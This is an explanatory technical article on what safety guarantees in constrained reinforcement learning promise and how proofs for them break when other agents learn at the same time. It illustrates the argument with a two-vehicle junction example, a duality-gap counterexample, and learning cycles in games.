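# Safety guarantees when other agents are learning at the same time

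## What a safety guarantee promises, and what changes when other agents learn

A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or how badly, the agent will cause a specified harm during or after learning. Most work on such guarantees belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. Typical applications are robot arms with torque limits, drug dosing, power grids and driverless cars. The theory is extensive for a single agent in an unchanging environment but thin for several agents learning at the same time. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the multi-agent branch a young research area, and lists staying safe when the environment or the other agents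 change among the open problems.

### Costs and limits for one agent

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Learning repeatedly replaces the policy, and each policy $\pi_k$ in the sequence is called an iterate.

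A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on the total cost the agent may expect to run up:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Ignoring discounting, $J_c(\pi)$ is the probability of failure if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. The notation shows only $\pi$, but the expectation is also over transitions drawn from $P$, so the same policy can have a different cost under a different $P$.

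Take two vehicles that reach an unsignalled junction together. The first enters with probability $p$ and the second, independently, with probability $q$; a vehicle that does not enter waits. If both enter, they conflict, and the chance of that must stay at or below 0.10:

$$pq\le 0.10.$$

Suppose for now that the second vehicle always uses $q=0.2$. The first vehicle's goal is to get across, so its learner should raise $p$ to the highest value the limit allows, which is $0.10/0.2=0.5$.

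### Four promises that all go by "safe"

An average guarantee bounds cost over training as a whole. Over $K$ episodes, an episode being one run of the task from start to finish, the quantity to control is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

and a typical proof shows that this sum grows more slowly than $K$, so that any average excess shrinks towards zero. Negative terms count. A learner that never enters the junction in odd episodes and always enters in even ones has conflict probabilities of 0 and 0.20, which average to exactly 0.10. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can score zero on this measure while being unsafe every second episode. The worry is practical. Primal-dual algorithms, which are popular because they scale well, raise a penalty on cost when the agent is over the limit and lower it when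 the agent is under, and they tend to swing back and forth.

The stricter count adds up only the excesses, $\sum_k [J_c(\pi_k)-d]_+$, where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). On the stricter count, the alternating driver accumulates 50 expected conflicts above the limit in a thousand episodes. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for this count wherever harm does not average out, as with thermal stress in a power grid or automated anaesthesia. Their algorithm trains against a slightly stricter limit and relaxes it towards the real one as its estimates improve. Its total excess stays nearly constant however long training runs, though individual policies may still exceed the limit. It can also lose more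 reward during training, since its total shortfall against the best safe policy can grow as fast as $K^{5/6}$, compared with $\sqrt{K}$ for methods that tolerate growing violations.

A per-iterate guarantee forbids that too. It requires $J_c(\pi_k)\le d$ for every $k$, including the first, and so the agent needs some knowledge before it starts. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume a starting policy that is known to satisfy the limits with room to spare. When the agent wants to try a candidate policy that it cannot yet vouch for, it tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode and falls back on the safe policy with probability

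$$\lambda=\frac{w-d}{w-\beta},$$

where $w$ is a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and $\beta$ an upper bound on the safe policy's cost. Say the safe policy enters the junction with probability 0.1 (cost 0.02) and the candidate with probability 0.9 (cost 0.18). Then $\lambda=0.08/0.16=0.5$, and the mixture costs exactly 0.10. With high probability the limit holds in all episodes at once.

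Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm from 2017, offers a looser version. Each new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose the next action. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as near-satisfaction at each iteration, which is generous. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ the allowance is about 140. An agent that pays a cost of 1 at every step forever only reaches 100, so at those settings the bound excludes nothing.

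Everything so far concerns expected cost. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$ the first vehicle's policy is within the limit, and one crossing in ten still ends in conflict. A per-trajectory guarantee rules out the individual conflict. Wachi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\Big]=1,$$

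with $\gamma_c$ a discount factor for costs. If the budget $\xi$ is zero and every forbidden state carries a cost, no run ever enters one. The usual device is a shield, a component that blocks actions which could lead to a violation, whatever the learner prefers. A shield needs reliable knowledge of where each action may lead.

A clean record in tests is weaker than a guarantee. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) trained three simulated agents with a central layer that corrected all their actions together. They saw no collisions under normal conditions across 8,000 episodes, repeated with ten random seeds, but they state that the method does not guarantee zero violations.

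A guarantee in the limit concerns only where learning ends up. Müller and colleagues define last-iterate convergence to mean that the excess $[J_c(\pi_k)-d]_+$ and the shortfall in reward both go to zero as $k$ grows. This definition alone does not bound the cost of any particular iterate.

Papers define "hard constraint" differently. Zuo and Stradi use the term for limits on expected cost that hold in every episode. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reserves it for constraints the agent must never violate and calls limits that hold in expectation soft, so Zuo and Stradi's constraints would be soft under its definition.

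Four versions of the first vehicle, all facing a second vehicle that keeps to $q=0.2$, show how far the promises come apart:

| Entry probability in episode $k$ | Chance of conflict | Average | Every iterate | In the limit | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0, 0.20, 0, 0.20, … | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| $0.5+0.5/k$ | $0.10+0.10/k$ | approached | broken | kept | broken |
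| 0.5 throughout | 0.10 | kept | kept | kept | broken |
| any, with a lock that admits one vehicle at a time | 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept |

### Where the other learner enters the mathematics

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. Each agent chooses its own action and has its own reward, and the next state depends on all the actions together, through $T(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$. Adding cost limits makes it a constrained Markov game. At the junction, $T$ describes the physics, which never changes: vehicles conflict if two enter together, but not if one enters alone.

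Agent $i$ does not control the others' actions, though, and meets them only as part of what happens next. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces:

$$T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The product is the probability that the others choose that combination, and the sum averages the game's transitions over all combinations. For the first vehicle, on entering the junction,

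$$T_1(\text{conflict}\mid\text{approach},\text{enter})=1\cdot q+0\cdot(1-q)=q.$$

As long as the second driver's habit stays constant, it is a fixed part of the first vehicle's world, and the first vehicle faces an ordinary Markov decision process. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2020) makes this point. Every single-agent theorem then applies. When the second agent learns, $\pi_j$ changes and $T_i$ changes with it, while $T$ stays the same. The first vehicle's world becomes nonstationary, meaning that the same action in the same state no longer has the same distribution of results.

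Suppose the second vehicle learns that entering more often gets it home sooner, and moves from $q=0.2$ to $q=0.6$. The first vehicle still uses $p=0.5$, so the chance of conflict is now $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, three times the limit. To comply again, the first vehicle would have to cut $p$ to one in six. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point about rewards, which also applies to costs: an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the underlying game stay the same.

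Of the four rows in the table, only the lock remains safe when $q$ changes to 0.6, because it restrains both vehicles. The coin-tossing mixture fails like the others, since its overall entry probability is also 0.5. Zuo and Stradi allow an adversary to change the agent's losses in every episode, but their model keeps the transition probabilities fixed and draws the costs from one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't cover other agents whose learning changes either of these.

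Ordinary noise averages out as data accumulate, but the first vehicle can't rely on this for changes in the second vehicle's behavior. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this kind of nonstationarity to the structured learning process of the other agents. That learning can include a response to the first vehicle itself. If the first vehicle becomes more cautious, the second finds the junction clear more often and may learn to enter more. More data about the old $q$ will not reveal this response, though a cap on how far $q$ can move in total (a variation budget) would at least limit the damage.

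The single-agent view still fails when cost limits are added. In *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), a referee recommends an action to each player. If all the others follow a known recommendation policy, the remaining player's problem reduces to a constrained Markov decision process. But every player solves its own version at the same time, which, in the paper's words, "undermines our simplifying single-agent abstraction".

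### Learning and reacting

An agent can change its behaviour from moment to moment without learning. The classic example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Because this rule never changes, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) class tit-for-tat as a stationary strategy in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. If an opponent includes the last round's moves in its description of the state, the transition probabilities it faces are constant.

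A driver who brakes on seeing another vehicle edge forward is reacting in this sense. If that vehicle's state records that it edged forward, the probability that the driver yields is a fixed number, which the vehicle can estimate and a proof can use.

Learning by parameter updates works differently. The policy depends on parameters $\theta$, the weights of a neural network for instance, and between episodes a rule such as

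$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\pi)$$

moves them in the direction that raises expected reward, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. Now the braking habit itself may be different tomorrow, and nothing in the state of today's crossing shows by how much. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues keep the two levels apart by defining a policy generating function, which maps an agent's history of observations to a policy; the policy then picks the actions.

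The boundary between fixed and learning agents depends partly on how the system is described. An agent with frozen weights looks like a learner to the other agents if its memory carries over from one episode to the next. Kim and colleagues note that if each agent's update depends only on the current situation, the successive joint policies form a Markov chain. An observer who could read every agent's parameters would see one large process with constant rules, but the first vehicle sees only whether the other one entered.

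### When both update at once

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute the main difficulty of guaranteeing safety among decentralised agents to the combination of a nonstationary environment for each agent and constraints that depend on several agents' states. Such constraints are called coupled, and $pq\le0.10$ is about the simplest example. Neither vehicle can tell from its own policy alone whether this constraint holds.

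If both vehicles start with an entry rate of 0.2, the probability of conflict is 0.04, well below the limit of 0.1. Each learner correctly measures the other's rate as 0.2 and calculates that it can raise its own to 0.5. Both do so in the same round, and the probability of conflict rises to 0.25. In the next round, each measures the other's rate as 0.5 and returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Although each learner knows the other's current policy exactly and respects the limit in every calculation, together they exceed it every second round, and the average probability of conflict, 0.145, is also above the limit.

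## Finding where a single-agent proof assumes that the others stand still

Few safety proofs state outright that the other agents keep their policies fixed. The assumption is usually implicit in the notation, where a transition rule $P$ or a cost $c$ has no episode index and is therefore the same in every episode. One way to check such a proof is to write $P_k$ and $c_k$ throughout, let both depend on what the other agents do in episode $k$, and look for the first line that no longer follows.

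### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves one entry towards what the agent has just observed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\big].$$

For bounded rewards, the classical theorem has three conditions. Every action must occur in every state infinitely often. The learning rate $\alpha$ must shrink so that the rates sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. For each $s$ and $a$, the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ must always come from the same distributions. The table then converges to $Q^*$, the solution of the Bellman equation $Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma\max_b Q^*(s',b)]$.

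The learner can mostly secure the first two conditions itself, by exploring and by setting $\alpha$. It cannot control the third, which fails once another agent learns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that the Bellman equation still has a solution at each moment, but the solution changes as the other agent learns. An opponent that reacts without learning causes difficulty only if the agent cannot observe the memory that the opponent's reactions depend on, in which case the problem is partially observable.

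Suppose the first vehicle at the junction gets a reward of 1 for crossing alone, −2 for a conflict and 0 for waiting, and each crossing is a complete episode. If the second vehicle enters with probability $q$, entering is worth $(1-q)-2q=1-3q$ to the first, which is 0.4 when $q=0.2$ and −0.8 when $q=0.6$. With $\alpha=1/n$ on the $n$-th entry, which satisfies the theorem, the first vehicle's estimate of the value of entering is the average of all its rewards for entering so far. After 1,000 entries at $q=0.2$, this estimate is near 0.4. If the second vehicle then switches to $q=0.6$, the first needs about 500 more entries before its estimate drops below zero, the value of waiting, and about 300 of those entries end in conflict. The shrinking step averages out noise but also slows the response to a real change. A constant step of 0.1 would bring the estimate below zero about four entries after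 the switch. But it would violate the theorem's second condition, and even against an unchanging opponent at $q=0.2$ the estimate would keep fluctuating around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.28.

Stored data make this worse. Many deep-learning versions of Q-learning train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. As Garrido-Merchán observes, those transitions came from a joint policy that no longer exists, so correcting for the agent's own policy changes is not enough. Training a central critic, a value estimate that takes everyone's actions as input, is not enough either, because the joint policy it evaluates is still changing.

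Exploration has a similar effect. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that independent Q-learners learn values for whatever the other agents did during training. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two agents, three actions and a shared reward. The reward is 10, 6 or 4 if both agents choose the first, second or third action, −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Two Q-learners that rely on these averages settle on the third action and receive 4 instead of 10. Their estimates were accurate for a partner choosing at random, but the partner soon stopped doing so.

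Learning can still succeed when the theorem no longer applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2003 grid game in which independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an algorithm that could also see the other agent's rewards. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that learners converge with high probability once they come close enough to a strict Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which any agent would do worse if it alone changed its policy. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that convergence from any starting point without extra information has been proved only for two-player games in which the players' interests are either opposed or shared. An auditor who finds a Q-learning guarantee outside these cases should ask for a new proof.

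### Confidence sets and learned models

Safe exploration usually rests on a confidence set, a range of models that contains the truth with high probability. The learner plans for the worst model in the range. OptPess-LP, an algorithm from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, is a clean example to audit. It starts with a policy that it knows to be safe, and with that policy's cost. For each state, action and step of the episode it counts the visits $N$ in all past episodes, averages the observed costs and transitions, and computes a radius

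$$\beta=\sqrt{Z/N},$$

where $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. It then raises the estimated cost by $(1+H|\mathcal S|)\beta$, with $H$ the length of an episode and $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states, so that the surcharge covers errors in the transitions as well as in the costs. The learner uses only policies that stay within the limit at these inflated costs, and falls back on the safe policy until the estimates are good enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy ever exceeds the limit.

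The line to check is the one that averages the observed costs, because it assumes that each cost is a fixed number plus zero-mean noise. That assumption is wrong once the number changes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) makes the same assumption in a single lemma, which states that, with high probability, "the true transition kernel" lies in the confidence set in every episode. When others learn, each episode has a different kernel. The more recent zero-violation proof in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also places one true kernel in the confidence set and concludes from this that every policy is safe.

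At the junction, suppose the first vehicle has watched the second 1,000 times at $q=0.2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 95% interval from 0.157 to 0.243. The cautious learner plans for 0.243 and enters with probability $0.10/0.243\approx0.41$. If the second vehicle then changes to $q=0.6$, the chance of conflict rises to 0.25.

After another 1,000 observations, the pooled estimate is 0.4 and the interval has narrowed to between 0.37 and 0.43, which includes neither the old rate nor the new one. The learner now enters with probability 0.23, and the chance of conflict is 0.14, still over the limit. If it keeps pooling, it needs nearly 86,000 observations at the new rate before the interval reaches 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because the interval correctly covers the *average* of the second vehicle's past rates. The error is in the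 next line of the proof, which uses that average as the present rate.

The fallback policy can also become unsafe when the other agent's behavior changes. A policy that enters with probability 0.3 has a cost of 0.06 against $q=0.2$, well within the limit, but a cost of 0.18 against $q=0.6$, which exceeds it. An algorithm that switches to this policy when in doubt would then violate the limit.

The vocabulary can also mislead. Liu and colleagues call their model a "non-stationary" constrained Markov decision process, meaning that transitions may differ between steps within an episode. Everything stays the same from one episode to the next.

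*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) shows this staleness in simulation, with a safe region that moves over time. SafeOpt, an established method that gradually enlarges a set of decisions it has certified as safe, started from one safe decision and still classed it as safe after it had become unsafe. The paper's alternative, TVSafeOpt, widens each old interval by $L(t)$, the most that the safety function can change in one time step, before combining it with new data. In a simulated gas compressor station, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40% less of the truly safe region. Demand and wear caused the changes there, and the proof takes $L(t)$ as known. If other learning agents caused the changes instead, treating $L(t)$ as known would mean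 assuming a limit on how fast those agents can learn.

Proofs that rely on learned predictors of other agents' movements fail at a slightly different step. Many of these predictors come with a guarantee from conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a safety radius. For example, given 99 recorded walks by pedestrians, the method finds the largest gap between predicted and actual position in each walk and uses the 90th smallest of these gaps as the radius. The largest gap in the next walk will be within this radius with probability at least 0.9, provided that the next walk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that this reasoning is circular when a car plans its route using the radius, because the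 new route changes how pedestrians walk and the recorded walks no longer resemble the next one. The car's own update is enough to cause this, even if the pedestrians learn nothing.

Their repair enlarges the radius at each update. If $q_j$ is the radius calibrated under policy $\pi_j$, then

$$q_j+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

is valid for the next policy, where $\beta_T$ bounds how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's plan. This carries the guarantee across updates of the car, but not across learning by pedestrians. The derivation uses a single function for how pedestrians respond, the same in every episode, and a pedestrian who discovers that these cars always yield has a new function.

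Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to teams of robots, where recalibrating the safety margins changes how every robot moves. They also add a bound on the shift, which they can derive because each robot's controller is a known function of its margin. The learning rules of agents outside the team are rarely known in this way. As Binny (2025) notes in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, most conformal methods assume that the surrounding agents do not react at all.

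### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method turns the cost limit into a price. With $J_r$ the expected reward and $\lambda\ge0$ the price, also called the multiplier or dual variable, it works with

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

Two problems use this function, and they differ only in the order of the operations:

$$P^*=\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda),\qquad D^*=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda).$$

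The first, the primal, is the original constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, the inner minimum is $-\infty$; otherwise it is the policy's reward. The second, the dual, is the problem that primal-dual algorithms are designed to solve. For each value of the multiplier, the agent maximises its penalised reward with no limit. $D^*$ is never smaller than $P^*$. Strong duality means that $D^* = P^*$, and a proof that swaps the order of max and min needs this equality.

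With one agent, strong duality holds. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) recall in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that the problem is not convex in the policy, but becomes a linear programme when written in terms of occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the attainable measures form a convex set because for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies lie halfway between theirs. A linear programme with a finite optimum has no duality gap.

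Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a two-agent problem in which the gap opens. The agents act once, in a single state, each choosing action 1 or action 2. They receive the same reward, and they incur a cost only when both choose action 2:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}3&2\\2&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad d=\tfrac12.$$

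Let the agents choose action 2 independently, with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The expected reward is

$$3-x-y+3xy,$$

and the expected cost is $xy$, which must not exceed ½. For any given product $xy$, the reward is highest when $x=y$, so the primal problem reduces to maximising $3-2x+3x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.707$. This curve starts at 3, dips to 2.67 at $x=1/3$ and climbs to about 3.09 at the right-hand end. So $P^*\approx3.09$, with both agents choosing action 2 about 71% of the time and the cost exactly at the limit.

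For the dual, fix $\lambda$ and maximise

$$3-x-y+3xy+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-xy\big).$$

The expression is linear in $x$ and linear in $y$, so its maximum lies at a corner, where both agents act deterministically. It equals $3+\lambda/2$ if both choose action 1 and $4-\lambda/2$ if both choose action 2. If they choose different actions, it is always lower than if both choose action 1. The larger of the two values is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where both equal 3.5, so $D^*=3.5$ and strong duality fails. There are exactly two solutions at $\lambda=1$. In one, both agents choose action 1, which is safe but earns 3, less than the primal optimum. In the other, both choose action 2, which has a cost of 1, twice the limit.

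A learning algorithm that follows the dual can swing between the two solutions. Suppose the agents always maximise the penalised reward exactly, and the algorithm then changes $\lambda$ by 0.4 times the excess cost. At $\lambda=0.9$ both agents choose action 2, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.1. At $\lambda=1.1$ both choose action 1, and $\lambda$ falls back to 0.9. The reward averages 3.5 and the cost averages ½, so an average guarantee holds even though every second iterate has a cost of twice the limit. Averaging each agent's own policy doesn't help, because at $x=y=\tfrac12$ the cost is 0.25 but the reward is 2.75, below that of either solution.

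The gap arises because independent agents cannot coordinate their random choices. A single controller acting for both could toss a coin and play action 1 for both on heads and action 2 for both on tails. That earns 3.5 at a cost of ½, exactly the dual value. Two independent policies cannot reproduce this distribution, because the probability of each pair of actions is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If both matching pairs can occur, so can mismatches. At $\lambda=1$ the penalised reward is 3.5 minus the probability of a mismatch. At the primal optimum that probability is 0.41, which accounts for the whole gap between 3.5 and 3.09. The single-agent argument requires mixtures of policies to be available, but independent agents cannot produce some of them.

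This calculation doesn't involve time. Both agents know the matrices, no data can go stale, and slower learning would change none of the numbers. A bound on how fast the others learn therefore doesn't help here, though it would at least limit the error in a Q-table or a confidence interval. The counterexample doesn't show that every coupled problem has a gap, and Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods have produced good experimental results in cooperative games. As an alternative, they propose an algorithm in which the agents take turns updating.

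Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, identify two more lines to check in proofs of this kind. The first is the conclusion, which for the usual algorithm limits only expected discounted cost. To limit the chance of a violation over the near term instead, the cost in the penalty can be replaced with an indicator of violation, minus a tolerated probability. The second is the value estimate. The penalised reward changes whenever $\lambda$ does, so an estimate can go out of date before any agent has changed its policy. In the example above, joint action 2 ranks first under values learned at $\lambda=0.9$ (3.55 against 3.45), but the order is reversed at $\lambda=1.1$. For a fixed policy, the value changes linearly with $\lambda$, and Tabas and colleagues build that dependence into the estimator.

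### A checklist for the audit

A reader can check an unfamiliar proof by first listing every quantity that the learner estimated or the designers assumed, along with the policies under which each one holds, including the learner's own. The reader can then find each later line that uses one of these quantities and check under which policies it must hold for that line to follow.

| Quantity in the proof | Whose policies it reflects | What later lines require |
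|---|---|---|
| Q-table or replay buffer | Everyone's during training, exploration included | The same rewards and transitions at every update |
| Confidence interval for costs or transitions | The others' past policies, pooled | Contains the value for the coming episode |
| Cost of the known safe policy | The others' when someone measured it | Stays below the limit whenever the learner falls back on it |
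| Safety radius around a prediction | The learner's last policy and the others' reactions to it | The next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, or a bound covers the shift |
| Bound on drift or on reactions | The others' as the designers imagined them | Remains an upper bound while the others learn |
| Trust-region bound on the cost of an update | The others' just before the update | The others hold still until the update is complete |
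| Dual value or multiplier | All agents' jointly, with no data involved | Mixtures of joint policies are available to agents acting independently |

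## Checking whether joint learning settles, cycles or never converges

Most of the failures in the audit would disappear if the agents eventually stopped changing, because single-agent theorems would apply from then on. Research on whether learners settle is mostly about convergence to a Nash equilibrium in games without cost limits. A safety proof only needs the agents to settle at a point whose cost is within the limit, even if that point is not a Nash equilibrium.

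### A spiral in two variables

In the smallest example each learner controls one number. One learner chooses $x$ to make $f(x,y)=xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-0.1\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+0.1\,x_k.$$

When both lines are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=1.01\,\big(x_k^2+y_k^2\big).$$

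With a step size of $\eta$, the squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied by $1+\eta^2$ at each step, even though both gradients are exact. At $\eta = 0.1$, it grows by 1% a step and doubles about every 70 steps. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't stop it. The learners stay on a circle only in the limit of infinitely small steps. If they take turns, with the second learner responding to the first learner's updated value $x_{k+1}$, they stay on an ellipse and get no closer to equilibrium in the long run.

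### Recurrence in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that a large family of algorithms, called Follow the Regularized Leader, circles in such games. Each player keeps a score $y_a$ for every action $a$, the total payoff that the action would have earned so far, and plays the mixed strategy

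$$x=\arg\max_{x'}\ \big\{\langle y,x'\rangle-h(x')\big\},$$

where $h$ is a penalty that stops the strategy from jumping to a single action. An entropy penalty gives the widely used multiplicative-weights algorithm.

The theorem covers the continuous-time version of these algorithms, even when the two players use different penalties. It applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, such as matching pennies. From almost every starting point, the pair of strategies returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

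The proof uses two facts. First, the motion preserves volume in the space of score differences, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a certain quantity stays constant along each path and keeps the path bounded; in the $xy$ example, it is $x^2+y^2$. Recurrence then follows from an 1890 theorem of Poincaré.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep cycling among the rest. They converge to a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is in pure strategies (nobody randomises).

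While the policies keep changing, each player's average regret still falls in proportion to $1/t$ whatever the opponent does, and each player's time-averaged strategy converges to equilibrium. A proof of low regret is therefore not evidence that the policies themselves settle.

### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may not converge. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that many economists saw such learning as the natural justification for Nash equilibrium until Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964.

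One version of Shapley's game has a matcher and a dodger, each with actions 1, 2 and 3. The matcher earns 1 if the two actions are equal. The dodger earns 1 if its action is the next one round (2 against 1, 3 against 2, 1 against 3). All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium both choose at random, but fictitious play spirals away from it and into a cycle of six combinations:

$$(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(2,2)\to(2,3)\to(3,3)\to(3,1)\to(1,1).$$

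Each switch has to outweigh a longer history than the one before, so in this version each combination eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, and each lap lasts about 9.9 times as long as the previous lap.

Suppose one of the six combinations is dangerous and carries a penalty of 1, while the others carry none. The running average of the penalty rises to about 0.35 by the end of each visit to the dangerous combination and falls to about 0.05 before the next. With a limit of 0.2, even a guarantee on the average fails in every cycle, however long training continues. The lengthening cycles also make a common convergence check unreliable. If a tester declares success once the agents' actions have stayed the same for 10,000 rounds, this system will eventually pass, even though the agents will later change their actions.

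Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for such cycles. They draw a node for each combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching alone. While the players stay at a node, their cumulative payoffs grow at a constant rate, so a matrix describes each switch and the product of these matrices describes one lap of the cycle. The cycle is stable if this product has a dominant real eigenvalue and play starting from its eigenvector visits the nodes in the right order, spending some time at each. In the game above, that eigenvalue is about 9.9, so each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before.

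The test runs in polynomial time and gives the same answer for best-response dynamics (the continuous form of fictitious play) and the replicator dynamic (the continuous form of multiplicative weights). A quicker sufficient condition is that no arrow leads out of the cycle. However, the test requires the full payoff table and a proposed cycle to check. If that cycle fails, the learners may still follow another cycle or behave chaotically.

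### How common non-convergence is

To find out whether such games are rare, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew games at random. Each had two players with 50 actions apiece, and a parameter $\Gamma$ set the correlation between their payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). The players learned by a rule that economists use to model people in experiments. It gives each action $i$ an attraction $Q_i$ and a probability $x_i$:

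$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\text{payoff}_i(t),\qquad x_i(t)\propto e^{\beta Q_i(t)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours actions with high attraction.

Strategies settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, the strategies usually didn't settle. Some runs ended in limit cycles and others in chaos, where tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction is practically impossible. In the most chaotic example, an action could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for a long time and then suddenly become common. A dangerous action that behaved like this could fail to appear in months of testing.

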